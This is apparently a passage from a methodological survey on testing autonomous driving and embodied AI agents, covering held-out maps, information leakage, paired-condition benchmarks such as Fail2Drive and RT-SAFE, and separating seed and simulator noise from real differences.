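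The agent scored 28.6 on the Town13 routes when its training data included Town13 and 13.4 when it didn't, with a standard deviation across training seeds of 2.9 in both cases. Route completion fell only from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the drop in score came from infractions.

Gerstenecker and colleagues mention two possible reasons the score fell. The agent may have benefited from knowing Town13, or it may have done worse because its training data was less varied. Town13 had made up almost 40% of the data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating data from the other towns. Removing an equal amount of data from the other towns while keeping Town13 could help separate these explanations. If the score fell just as far, the loss of variety would be the likelier cause.

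PlanT 2.0's training data builds on the dataset of Zimmerlin and colleagues, who took their Town13 data from pieces of the 20 validation routes. The agent that scored 28.6 had therefore probably trained on parts of its own test, which is a greater advantage than training elsewhere in the town.

The 13.4 isn't a clean held-out result either, because the design was selected using Town13. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared nine ways of representing and generating the planned path, and they ran their main design comparisons on the Town13 routes. The version trained without Town13 used the winning design.

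### *Dreaming Across Towns*

*Dreaming Across Towns* kept its test towns out of both training and checkpoint selection. Its agents trained in Town05 and Town06. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers ran 20 episodes in those two towns, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest success rate. They then tested that checkpoint in Town03 and Town04, with 60 episodes over six fixed routes in each town, and repeated the whole process with five training seeds.

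The new method adds two training tasks, predicting the content of future camera views and learning features that don't reveal which training town the agent is in. Agents trained this way reached their destination in 36.6% of episodes in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04. The average of 61% doesn't show this difference, so the procedure requires separate results for each town.

The 95% intervals are 30.5% to 42.7% for Town03 and 84.0% to 87.2% for Town04. They cover variation between training seeds on these routes, but not variation between routes or towns, which can be much larger. One comparison agent, trained with randomly altered images, had success rates of 98% and 74% on two of the six Town03 routes and 0% on the other four. Its interval across training seeds is 27.6% to 31.4%. Treating the six routes as a random sample of Town03 routes instead gives an interval of 0% to about 76%.

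The agents received no directions, so at some junctions they could not know which turn the route took. This may explain some of the zeros.

This study's results are evidence about finding the way on new roads, but its low collision rates are little evidence about avoiding collisions there. The plain version of the agent had just 0.02 collisions per kilometre in Town03, but it reached its destination in only 5.3% of episodes. The roads had no other traffic, and an episode ended if the car stayed off the road for one second, often before it could hit anything.

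### A safety layer that worked on several layouts

Some results do carry over to new maps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) added a safety layer to agents in highway-env, a lightweight driving simulator. The layer predicts how much space each of several possible action sequences would leave around the car and rejects those that would leave too little. If it rejects them all, it takes a cautious action such as braking.

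Tomashevskiy developed the layer on a layout where traffic merges, then tested it on three others. The collision rates are averages over two learning algorithms and five rates of change in the traffic conditions:

| Layout | Relative reduction | Collision rate without the layer | Collision rate with the layer | Collisions prevented per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 97.1% | 11.76% | 0.34% | 11.4 |
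| Racetrack | 95.7% | 7.94% | 0.35% | 7.6 |
| Intersection | 92.0% | 6.18% | 0.49% | 5.7 |
| Merge (main layout) | 87.2% | 14.76% | 1.88% | 12.9 |

The layer reduced collisions by a similar proportion on every layout, although the agents' collision rate without it differed by more than a factor of two. The absolute reduction varied more, at about 13 collisions per 100 episodes on the merge layout and about 6 at the intersection. Someone who knew only the merge results could have predicted that the layer would prevent most collisions at an intersection, but not how many it would prevent per 100 episodes.

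The consistency probably comes from the layer's reliance on the distance to other vehicles, which matters on every layout. An agent that has learned where a particular road bends can't apply that knowledge to a different layout.

Three things weaken this evidence. The highway row exactly matches the average of the detailed results that Tomashevskiy reports for the merge layout, so the labels of these two rows may be swapped. If so, the reductions on the three held-out layouts range from 87% to 96% rather than from 92% to 97%. Tomashevskiy also does not state whether the agents were retrained on each layout. If they were, the study shows that the method works on several layouts, but not that one trained agent can move safely between them. Finally, three layouts is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random, passing all three would show only that the layer works on at least 37% of layouts,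 by the bound on the share of maps passed.

### Generating thousands of maps

Hand-built towns are expensive, so driving researchers have only a dozen or so. *Procedural generation* avoids this limit because a program builds each map from a random number. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated this way. The random number determines each level's layout, its appearance and where things start.

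*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test, in which an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in easy mode or 500 in hard mode. The agent then plays test levels drawn from all those the game can generate. The *generalisation gap* is the agent's average score on the training levels minus its average score on the test levels.

With few training levels, an agent can score well by memorising what to do in each, which doesn't help on a new level. As the number of levels grows, memorising becomes harder and rules that work on many levels become more useful, so the score on new levels rises towards the training score. This can take many levels. Agents trained on 200 or 500 levels with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, still show a significant gap between the two scores in all 16 games. Driving is a different task, but this is a reason to doubt that an agent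 trained in one or two towns has learned to drive in towns generally.

*PAC-Bayes Control* turns the same idea into a guarantee. The method trains a robot on N example environments and calculates an upper limit on its average cost in new ones, where the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The robot picks its policy at random from a probability distribution, P. Before looking at the examples, the designer chooses a starting distribution, P₀. A standard bound of this type holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

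average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N examples + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the robot from its starting point. A robot that has adapted itself closely to the examples pays for this with a larger KL term and a weaker guarantee. If KL is 5 and δ is 0.05, the margin on top of the training cost is:

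| Independent example environments | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70 percentage points |
| 100 | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points |

If a robot never collided in ten training environments, this bound guarantees only that it will collide at most 70% of the time in new ones. With 10,000 training environments, the limit falls to 3%. The guarantee needs no held-out maps because it accounts for the robot having learned from the same environments used to calculate it.

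The formula requires the examples to be independent draws from the same population as the new environments. The margin shrinks with more examples because chance differences between independent environments tend to cancel out. Suppose a designer makes 100 slightly different copies of each of ten obstacle courses. The formula with N = 1,000 gives a margin of 8 points, but if the copies are nearly identical, the robot has seen little more than ten environments, and the correct margin is closer to 70 points. CARLA's hand-made towns don't meet the condition either.

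A program that builds each environment from a new random number meets the condition automatically. *PAC-Bayes Control* applies the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a real drone that flies between obstacles. But if a program never makes a dead end, neither the bound nor a test on a million new environments provides evidence about dead ends.

### How information leaks from held-out maps

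A map can influence an agent without appearing in its training data. This commonly happens in four ways, each of which leaves different signs.

#### Choosing checkpoints on the test map

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 5%, and a developer runs each for 100 episodes on the held-out map. By luck, some will have fewer than five collisions. If the developer reports only the one with the fewest, its observed rate will be about 2% on average. Reporting only the best of several training seeds has the same effect.

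Rerunning the chosen checkpoint on the same map with new environment seeds exposes this kind of luck, because the collision rate goes back up. But some checkpoints are better suited to one map than to others, as the swings in Town05 suggest. Their advantage persists when they are rerun on the same map and disappears only on another map. Readers should be suspicious of any report that gives held-out results without naming the maps used for selection.

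#### Sharing objects and scenarios

A held-out town may contain the same cars, pedestrians and staged events as the training town. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their agent reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in its training data. Testing in a town with the same mix of vehicles would not reveal this weakness.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found a clearer case by editing one of CARLA's construction sites. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve, as if the obstacle were in the agent's lane. When they left the warning sign in place but removed the traffic cones behind it, the agent did not react to the obstacle. It had learned a response to the cones that would work in any town with standard construction sites. Testers can check for this by altering familiar objects, as *Fail2Drive* does with its paired routes, or by holding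 out some object and scenario types along with the maps.

#### Overlapping routes

Two routes can have different start points and still use the same streets. In the 2017 CARLA tests, the starts and destinations in Town 1 differed from those in training. But the routes averaged 770 metres in a town with 2.9 km of road, so four average routes were together about as long as the entire network. The 83% success rate in the training town therefore mostly reflects driving on familiar streets.

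Automatic route generators can also produce the same route twice, so Klingner and colleagues removed the duplicates. A more thorough check is to measure how much of each test route lies on a training or selection route. If the agent does much better on the routes with more overlap, it has probably memorised some of the streets.

#### Years of tuning to one public map

This leak can occur even if every research group follows the rules. Each group trains its agent in Town 1 and tests it in Town 2, but later groups build on the designs that do well in Town 2. After several years, everyone uses designs chosen partly for their results there. The rise from 42% to 100% in Town 2 is partly real progress and perhaps partly adaptation to that town. A clear drop in a new town of the same kind, with the same traffic and scoring, would be a sign of adaptation. NoCrash results can't show whether this happened,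 because NoCrash changed the traffic and scoring but kept the town.

Keeping the test map secret, as the Leaderboard does with Town14, prevents developers from training on it, but they can still submit several times and keep the best score. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical agents differ by more than one point between submissions. The best score they list for that test was 6.9, so luck could affect the ranking. A map generator offers better protection because the tester can generate new maps for each test.

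## Changing one condition at a time on the same map

A held-out map changes the road layout, the scenery and the traffic all at once, so any of them might explain why an agent does worse there. To find the cause, a tester can stay on one map and change a single condition.

### The paired design

The tester runs the agent from a chosen starting state, with a chosen route and traffic. Then they return to the same starting state, change one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with a deer, and run the agent again. The average difference in outcome over many such pairs of runs estimates the effect of the change.

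In the notation used earlier, the agent's failure rate on map j is μ + aⱼ. Suppose a change adds δ to the failure rate on average across maps, plus a further bⱼ on map j in particular. Then

- failure rate without the change: μ + aⱼ
- failure rate with the change: μ + aⱼ + δ + bⱼ
- difference: δ + bⱼ

The aⱼ cancels, so a difficult map can't make a harmless change look harmful. The tester can therefore conclude that the change itself raised the failure rate at the locations tested. But the estimate holds only for that map, because bⱼ doesn't cancel. Fog, for example, may matter little in a town of long straight roads and a great deal in one with hidden junctions.

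A paired test doesn't give an overall failure rate either, even for its own map. That rate is Σ w_c f_c, where f_c is the failure rate under condition c and w_c is how often the condition occurs. The test estimates f_c for the conditions the tester chose, and testers usually choose conditions because they are revealing rather than common. An agent that drives into every wall painted to look like a road could still have a low failure rate, because such walls are very rare.

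Two runs with the same environment seed can still differ by chance. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scene five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. Testers therefore need to repeat the runs both with and without the changed condition.

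### Fail2Drive: familiar and unfamiliar situations

*Fail2Drive*, released in April 2026, has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA's Town13. One route in each pair has an ordinary CARLA situation. The other has the same roads, traffic and destination but adds a scenario from one of 17 new classes. Some of these scenarios contain things the agent should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road. Others contain unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, unfamiliar things to brake for, or situations that require new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

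The researchers tested seven learned agents with three evaluation seeds each. A run succeeds if the agent finishes without a collision, traffic violation or timeout. Driving too slowly or straying from the lane doesn't count as a failure (*AutoAgent0*, 2026).

| Agent | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
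| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The headline 22.8% average fall in success rate is the mean of the seven relative falls, and the average fall in absolute terms is 15 percentage points. A small fall doesn't necessarily mean an agent drives well. Orion's success rate fell the least, but it still succeeded less often on the altered routes than four of the other agents.

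The average also depends on the mix of scenarios. *Fail2Drive* reports that, for the four best learned agents, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate fell by 54% in situations that needed new behaviour, by 34% with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, and by 7% with unfamiliar things to brake for. With more animals and fewer blocked roads in the benchmark, the average drop would have been smaller for the same agents.

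#### The blocked road and the printed wall

In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the agent has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 70%, even though it gets every object's exact position from the simulator. TF++ had the smallest drop, 27%, but it didn't stop reliably either. In one run it detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed.

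In another scenario, a large wall stands across the road, and in four cases out of five it has a full-size photograph of a road on it. The combined scores of all four agents fell from around 100 to zero because no run succeeded and the score is a harmonic mean that includes the success rate. SimLingo, which uses a single camera, adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the picture. TF++ also crashed, even though the picture doesn't change what its LiDAR measures.

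The matching route is an empty road, so the route with the photograph adds both a wall and a picture. These agents already had trouble stopping for hay bales, so this pair of routes can't show that the photograph fooled them. Comparing the photograph with a plain brick wall in the same place would isolate the effect of the picture.

The altered construction sites come closer to changing only one condition. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TF++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0, so it depended on that sign. Without traffic cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, which again shows the reliance on cones described earlier.

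Even when two tests differ in only one condition, someone needs to look at what happened to explain a difference in their results. With stickers or snow on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises.

#### Can anyone solve these routes?

An agent's failure means little if the task is impossible. The rule-based expert in the table succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them have a solution. However, the expert reads the state of the world directly from the simulator, and the researchers extended it to handle these scenarios, so its success doesn't show that an agent could solve them from camera images alone.

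An expert's failure is weaker evidence about whether a route is passable than its success. In one scene built by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine juts into the lane but leaves at least 2.32 metres free for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. A tester who relied on the expert would have concluded that the route was impassable, but the learned agent HiP-AD got through cleanly in 20 of 36 runs. Measuring the gap is a better way to check whether the car can fit through.

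#### Newer agents

The gap on these routes is already shrinking. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains an agent on situations that arise from its own driving. Its success rate on the altered routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and the agent stopped at the blocked road although its training contained no such scenario. In *ROSE-Drive* by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the driving agent BridgeDrive succeeded on 95% of the ordinary routes and 75% of the altered ones. Adding a layer of hand-offs between the agent and separate driving skills raised these rates to 99% and 94%.

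Part of that last gain may come from fitting the system to the benchmark. Huang and colleagues revised their system using 68 of the 200 routes, although *Fail2Drive*'s rules reserve them all for testing. Before those revisions, the same layer raised another agent, AutoMoT, from 64% to 82% over all the routes, which is a fairer figure. On the 132 routes not used for revisions, the final system raised AutoMoT from 69% to 95%, but those routes come from the same town and the same list of scenario classes as the other 68.

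### RT-SAFE: pausing the world while the agent thinks

A condition can also be a rule of the simulator. Language models take seconds to choose an action, and many simulators pause the world while the model decides. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 games, explains that without the pause, a slow model would face a harder situation by the time it acted, so its score would mix the quality of its decisions with their speed. In a safety test, though, pausing the world leaves out the danger of deciding too slowly.

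Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SAFE*, measured the effect of the pause. Eight vision-language models, which take images and text as input, steered a delivery agent along 36 routes on five simulated city maps. At each step the model received camera images and picked one of 16 actions, such as moving up to four metres, turning or waiting. A run did not count as a safe success if the agent had a collision, broke a traffic rule or touched a hazard such as an oil patch.

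In the most crowded setting, each model attempted every route once with the world paused while the model was thinking and once with the world running, which gave 288 pairs of episodes. The agents completed 91.3% of episodes in the paused world and 94.1% in the running one. But safe successes fell from 57 (19.8%) to 2 (0.7%), and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per episode.

Of those 40.7 collisions, 34.3 happened while the models were thinking, which can't happen in a paused world. Collisions during actions also roughly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4, probably because the models were acting on outdated images.

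Task completion barely changed because most collisions only delayed the agent. Hitting a vehicle ended the episode at once and caused every failure in both modes. There were 25 such collisions in the paused world and 17 in the running one, so the most serious kind of accident did not become more common.

#### A different ranking

| Model | Collisions per episode, paused | Collisions per episode, running | Seconds per response, running |
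|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 1.2 | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 29.8 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.7 | 78.4 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.8 | 33.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.3 | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 4.0 | 71.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 | 36.8 | 10.2 |

The rank correlation between the two collision columns is about −0.05, so the paused test did not predict which model would collide least in the running world. Grok went from third best to worst, and Sonnet from seventh to second. Counting only the running-world collisions that happened during actions raises the correlation to about 0.45. With eight models neither figure is precise, but they suggest that the paused test did measure something about the quality of decisions, and that differences in thinking time had a larger effect on collisions in the running world.

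Other tests show when to expect such a reversal. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared a slow reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, with a fast decision model called Jev. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. *ARE* (2025) similarly ran time-critical assistant tasks with and without counting the model's thinking time, and counting it hurt slow reasoning models more than fast ones. But in the head-to-head games of *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 kept the highest win rate after the testers added each model's delay to the game, even though it took about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals took 4 to 7. *OmniGameArena* attributes this to both players having to sit through the same delays, but traffic keeps moving while a delivery robot's model is thinking.

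### How far to trust the RT-SAFE numbers

The comparison changed the prompt as well as whether the world kept running while the models thought. In the running world, the prompt warned the models that the scene would keep moving and encouraged shorter actions. The share of four-metre moves fell from 33% to 15%, and the number of decisions per episode rose from 46 to 60. More decisions mean more time spent thinking in traffic, so the advice may have caused collisions.

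It probably didn't cause most of the collisions. The models had about 0.57 collisions per decision while thinking. At that rate, 46 decisions would still produce about 27 such collisions, and adding the 3.3 from the paused world gives roughly nine times the paused total. This rough calculation assumes that the rate per decision would stay the same. Pan and colleagues found their reversal with the same instructions in both modes, although the clock information shown to the models changed.

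Xu and colleagues also kept the prompt constant and raised the models' reasoning effort above the default in the running world. Average collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, and seven of the eight models collided more. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, while those during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The extra reasoning may have improved the decisions a little, but the agents stood in the way for longer.

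The factor of 12.3 is less reliable as a measure of accidents. The simulator has no general rule for merging repeated contacts, so one pedestrian pressed against the agent can add several collisions to the total. The pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas real people would often walk around a robot that is standing still. Repeated counting doesn't affect the fall in safe successes, because a single contact is enough to stop an episode from counting as a safe success.

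Differences between models can also be partly luck. Xu and colleagues repeated eight of the routes with three environment seeds for four models:

| Model | Collisions per episode, mean ± standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.5 ± 2.7 |
| Inkling | 32.9 ± 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 55.1 ± 19.3 |

With spreads like these, the order of Gemini, Inkling and Sol in the main comparison (33.0, 36.6 and 36.8) means very little. The spread may also explain some odd results. Adding pedestrians and obstacles to the same scenes raised the average from 24.4 collisions per episode in the easiest setting to 40.7 in the hardest, but Fable's average fell from 25.4 to 18.9.

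The increase is much better supported than the ranking. Every model collided more in the running world, by a factor of 4.6 (Sonnet) to 30 (Inkling).

### A trained policy on two new maps

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the collisions. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded episodes from three of the maps and tested it on the other two. There were 16 tasks, each run with two environment seeds. They trained one version to imitate an expert planner with access to the simulator's internal state, and the others with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress and penalized collisions.

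| Agent | Success | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompt only | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Imitation | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's episodes | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's and own episodes | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

The best policy had about a ninth as many collisions per 100 metres as the untrained model and less than a third as many as the imitation agent. This is evidence that training also helps beyond the training maps. But the best policy hit vehicles as often as the imitation agent did, about four times in 32 episodes, and these were the collisions that ended an episode.

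The tests used the least crowded setting and a fixed delay of three seconds per decision, so the results aren't comparable with those of the eight larger models. The imitation agent's score also depended heavily on how it chose actions. When it always took its most probable action, its success rate dropped from 87.5% to 34.4%, because it gave waiting a slightly higher probability than moving at some crossings and sometimes waited there forever.

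### Choosing the conditions

A tester should use the claim to decide which conditions to test. If the claim covers deliveries on crowded pavements, the test should include crowding, thinking time and unfamiliar obstacles, but it probably doesn't need a wall with a photograph on it.

Only some of the changes should require a different action. If every altered route has a blocked road, an agent that always stops will look perfect. Bulat and colleagues therefore mixed passable and blocked gaps, and averaged two rates: how often the agent passed cleanly when it could, and how often it stopped when it had to. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. The usual driving score can reward the wrong choice. When two parked cars closed the road, SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

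Testing several levels of a condition also helps. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between the parked cars in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. An agent called TFv6 drove through the widest gap and stopped at the closed one, so a test of those two widths would have found no fault. But it began refusing to drive through at around 2.8 metres, and it refused in 8 of the 24 cases where the gap was passable.

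Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. An agent may handle a construction site and a crossing pedestrian separately but fail when the pedestrian appears while the agent is passing the site. *Fail2Drive* includes this combination as one of its 17 scenarios. After the single changes, the tester should try the combinations likely to occur under the conditions the claim covers.

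### Fragile and stable results

A result is fragile if it disappears when the tester changes something that shouldn't matter. The obvious things to vary are the environment seed, the exact level of the condition, the object that poses the hazard, the scoring thresholds and the computer that runs the test.

In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a result that depended on the computer they used. They trained a small model to imitate a scripted player in a real-time shooting game. To separate the effect of slow decisions from that of bad ones, they added a version of the scripted player that waited for the model's server before every move but then made its own choice. The delay alone lowered shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points in three studies on a Windows computer, but had no measurable effect on a Linux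 computer.

The model's worse decisions lost a similar number of points on both computers, 6.3 to 8.6 on one and 5.6 on the other. But this result was stable only within one scene of the game, and the difference reversed in another scene where the scripted player was weaker.

The results of Bulat and colleagues show that a tester may have to word a stable finding narrowly. TFv6 and TF++ stopped in all 12 of their runs at gaps too narrow to pass, and BridgeDrive and SimLingo stopped in none, so the contrast doesn't depend on the choice of random seed. But when turning left across oncoming traffic, TFv6 waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short, and TF++ waited at none. It is therefore a stable finding that TF++ stops when parked cars block the road, but it is false that TF++ stops whenever the way isn't clear.

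Changing one condition could also change how the agents ranked. SimLingo needed the widest gap of any agent to pass between two parked cars (3.38 metres), but the narrowest to pass between a vending machine and street barriers (2.44 metres). Changing the safety margins in the scoring rules reordered the middle agents but left the two best and two worst in place.

Retraining can undo even a very consistent result. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot in front of stacked cartons, and it stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was too narrow. After further training on other obstacles, it drove into the cartons in all 15 runs with too narrow a gap, though it passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough.

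## Separating seed noise from real differences

*MOVER* (2026) reports two results for a driving method called ResWorld on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The agent from training seed 0 had a driving score of 89.5, and the agent from training seed 1 had 87.4. According to the *FAQ* for LEAD, an open-source driving project, running the same trained agent again on Bench2Drive typically changes its score by one or two points. The gap of about two points between the seeds could therefore come from training, from testing or from both.

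### Four sources of variation

Four sources of chance can change a result even when the training method, the map and the conditions stay the same.

| Source | How to hold it fixed | How to measure it | A claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Test one saved agent | Train several agents the same way and compare their scores | "This training method is safer" |
| Environment seed | Reuse one list of seeds | Run one agent on many seeds | "This agent is safe in this kind of traffic on this map" |
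| Random choices by the agent | Fix the agent's random numbers, or make it always take its most probable action | Repeat one starting situation with new random numbers for the agent | "This agent handles this situation reliably" |
| Simulator that gives different results from identical inputs | Fix the time step and software version, and keep the computer's load low | Repeat episodes with every seed fixed | "This change caused the failure" |

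The claim determines which of these a test has to vary. A company that will deploy one particular agent can ignore the training seed, because it will never use the other agents the same method might have produced. A researcher who says a new training method reduces collisions has to train several agents with each method, from different seeds.

Removing an agent's random choices can change how well it performs. A language model's *temperature* sets how random its choices are, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable next piece of text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested a coding agent called DeepSWE-preview that fixed 31.4% of a set of software bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Testers should therefore use the temperature that the agent will have in deployment, and repeat the runs.

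A tester can separate the sources of noise by starting with everything fixed and letting one more factor vary at a time. Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs with identical seeds, and 5 points when the environment seed changes as well. The variances of independent sources add, so the environment seeds contribute a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4 points.

### Simulators that don't repeat exactly

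A 2018 CARLA release note compares two runs on the same machine with the same random seeds. For the first 20 seconds, the images differed only in a few places, where surface textures had loaded at different times. Then one pedestrian ran into another, the car had to wait, and the two runs diverged.

CARLA also reran the agents from its 2017 paper on the benchmark three times. With traffic, the imitation agent succeeded in 53% of episodes in the new town, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the runs, compared with 38% in 2017. CARLA attributes such discrepancies to randomness and to slightly different textures in the new version of the simulator. But the 15-point difference is about five standard deviations, so randomness is unlikely to be the main reason. Testers should therefore record the simulator's version as well as the seeds.

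Measures of rare events varied much more between runs. In the training town, the same agent drove an average of 50 km between drifts into the opposite lane, with a standard deviation of 23.6 km.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured the simulator's contribution directly. They set up six scenes at a T-junction in CARLA, with scripted cars and pedestrians and no driving agent, and ran each scene 1,000 times. For every moment of a scene, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs. These are the largest values:

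| Scene | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians | Under a trillionth of a metre | Under a trillionth of a metre |
| Two cars | 3 cm | 31 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | 7 cm | 59 cm |

In the last scene, one car hit the pedestrian. The other car was not involved, but its position also began to vary about five seconds later. A collision can therefore affect everything that happens afterwards in an episode. This is a problem if the tester counts every infraction on a long route, but not if the tester only checks whether the agent collided at all.

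Computer load also affected repeatability. When Chance and colleagues excluded everything after a collision and every run with the processors more than 75% busy, the largest deviation fell to 0.98 cm. Running many simulations at once on one machine saves time but may make the results less repeatable. For repeatable tests, Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed physics time step, fixed seeds, a single software version, and CARLA's synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the agent's command before each step.

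Repeating a test only a few times can miss rare variation between runs. In an early test by the same researchers, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than 10 cm. Someone who ran that test ten times would have had a 97% chance of seeing no difference.

A difference of a few centimetres matters only if it changes the verdict. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked at verdicts instead of positions in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). They cut the routes of an older CARLA leaderboard into 128 scenarios and ran the driving agent TF++ ten times on each, without changing the agent or the scenario. The number of infractions changed between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31%). Collisions with other vehicles varied the most.

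Recordings showed two different causes of the variation between runs. In one scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in what looked like the same way every time, but a bug made CARLA record anywhere from zero to five collisions. In another, the car met a red car at a four-way junction and sometimes crossed safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes crashed, probably because small differences in the vehicles' positions had grown into different decisions.

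Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lighter driving simulator, and the verdict for each scenario was the same in all ten runs. MetaDrive had a different agent and simpler roads without pedestrians, so the results aren't directly comparable with CARLA's. But the vehicles' paths also matched across runs, which is good evidence that MetaDrive repeats exactly in that setup.

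Some CARLA scenes also give identical results across runs. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a rule-based driver had the same speeds in all three runs of an emergency-braking scene. Testers therefore have to check whether results vary between runs for their own scenes and agents. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment.

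### Noise compared with reported gains

LEAD reports how much the driving score typically varies when one of its trained agents is rerun on three CARLA benchmarks. The score varies by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive, 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2, which has much longer routes, and about 1 on the Town13 routes. LEAD does not specify whether these figures are standard deviations or full ranges. They exclude variation between training runs because each rerun uses the same trained agent.

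The project's paper, *LEAD* (2025), improves a driving agent in three steps. Each score is an average over three seeds.

| Change | Gain on Bench2Drive | Gain on Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from an expert that sees only what the agent's sensors could show | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| Removing a late processing stage from the network | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Giving the agent three navigation points instead of one | 2.0 | 1.4 |
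| *Typical variation when rerunning one agent* | *1 to 2* | *5 to 7* |

If each version had been run only once, most of these gains would be hard to tell from noise. If the figure for Longest6 v2 is a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two equally good agents, each run once, would have a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points.

Averaging over three seeds makes it easier to separate real differences from noise. After the third step, which adds navigation points, the Bench2Drive score rose from 87.3 ± 0.5 to 89.3 ± 0.5. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the gain of 2.0 has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is probably real. On Longest6 v2, the score rose from 40.7 ± 2.9 to 42.1 ± 0.8 after the same step, but that gain of 1.4 is smaller than its standard error of 1.7. The extra navigation points may also help on long routes, but we can't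 tell from these runs.

The same check applies to sensor choice. In one version of the agent, adding LiDAR to the cameras raised the Bench2Drive score from 91.6 ± 0.7 to 94.7 ± 0.6, a clear gain. Adding radar as well raised it to 95.0 ± 0.7, a difference too small to show that radar helps on that benchmark.

A small spread in points can be large relative to the scores. On Town13, the best agent trained without data from that town scored only 3.5. TF++ scored 0.96 and 1.08 on those routes, and with a variation of about one point, that difference is not evidence that either result is better.

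### How many training seeds a comparison needs

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem several years before most testers of driving systems and language-model agents. Henderson and colleagues (2018) reported that published baselines were hard to reproduce and drew attention to the effect of random seeds. Colas and colleagues (2018) studied how many seeds a comparison needs. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting intervals instead of single averages. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, they also observed that researchers were running fewer repeats because they had moved to benchmarks that needed more computation.

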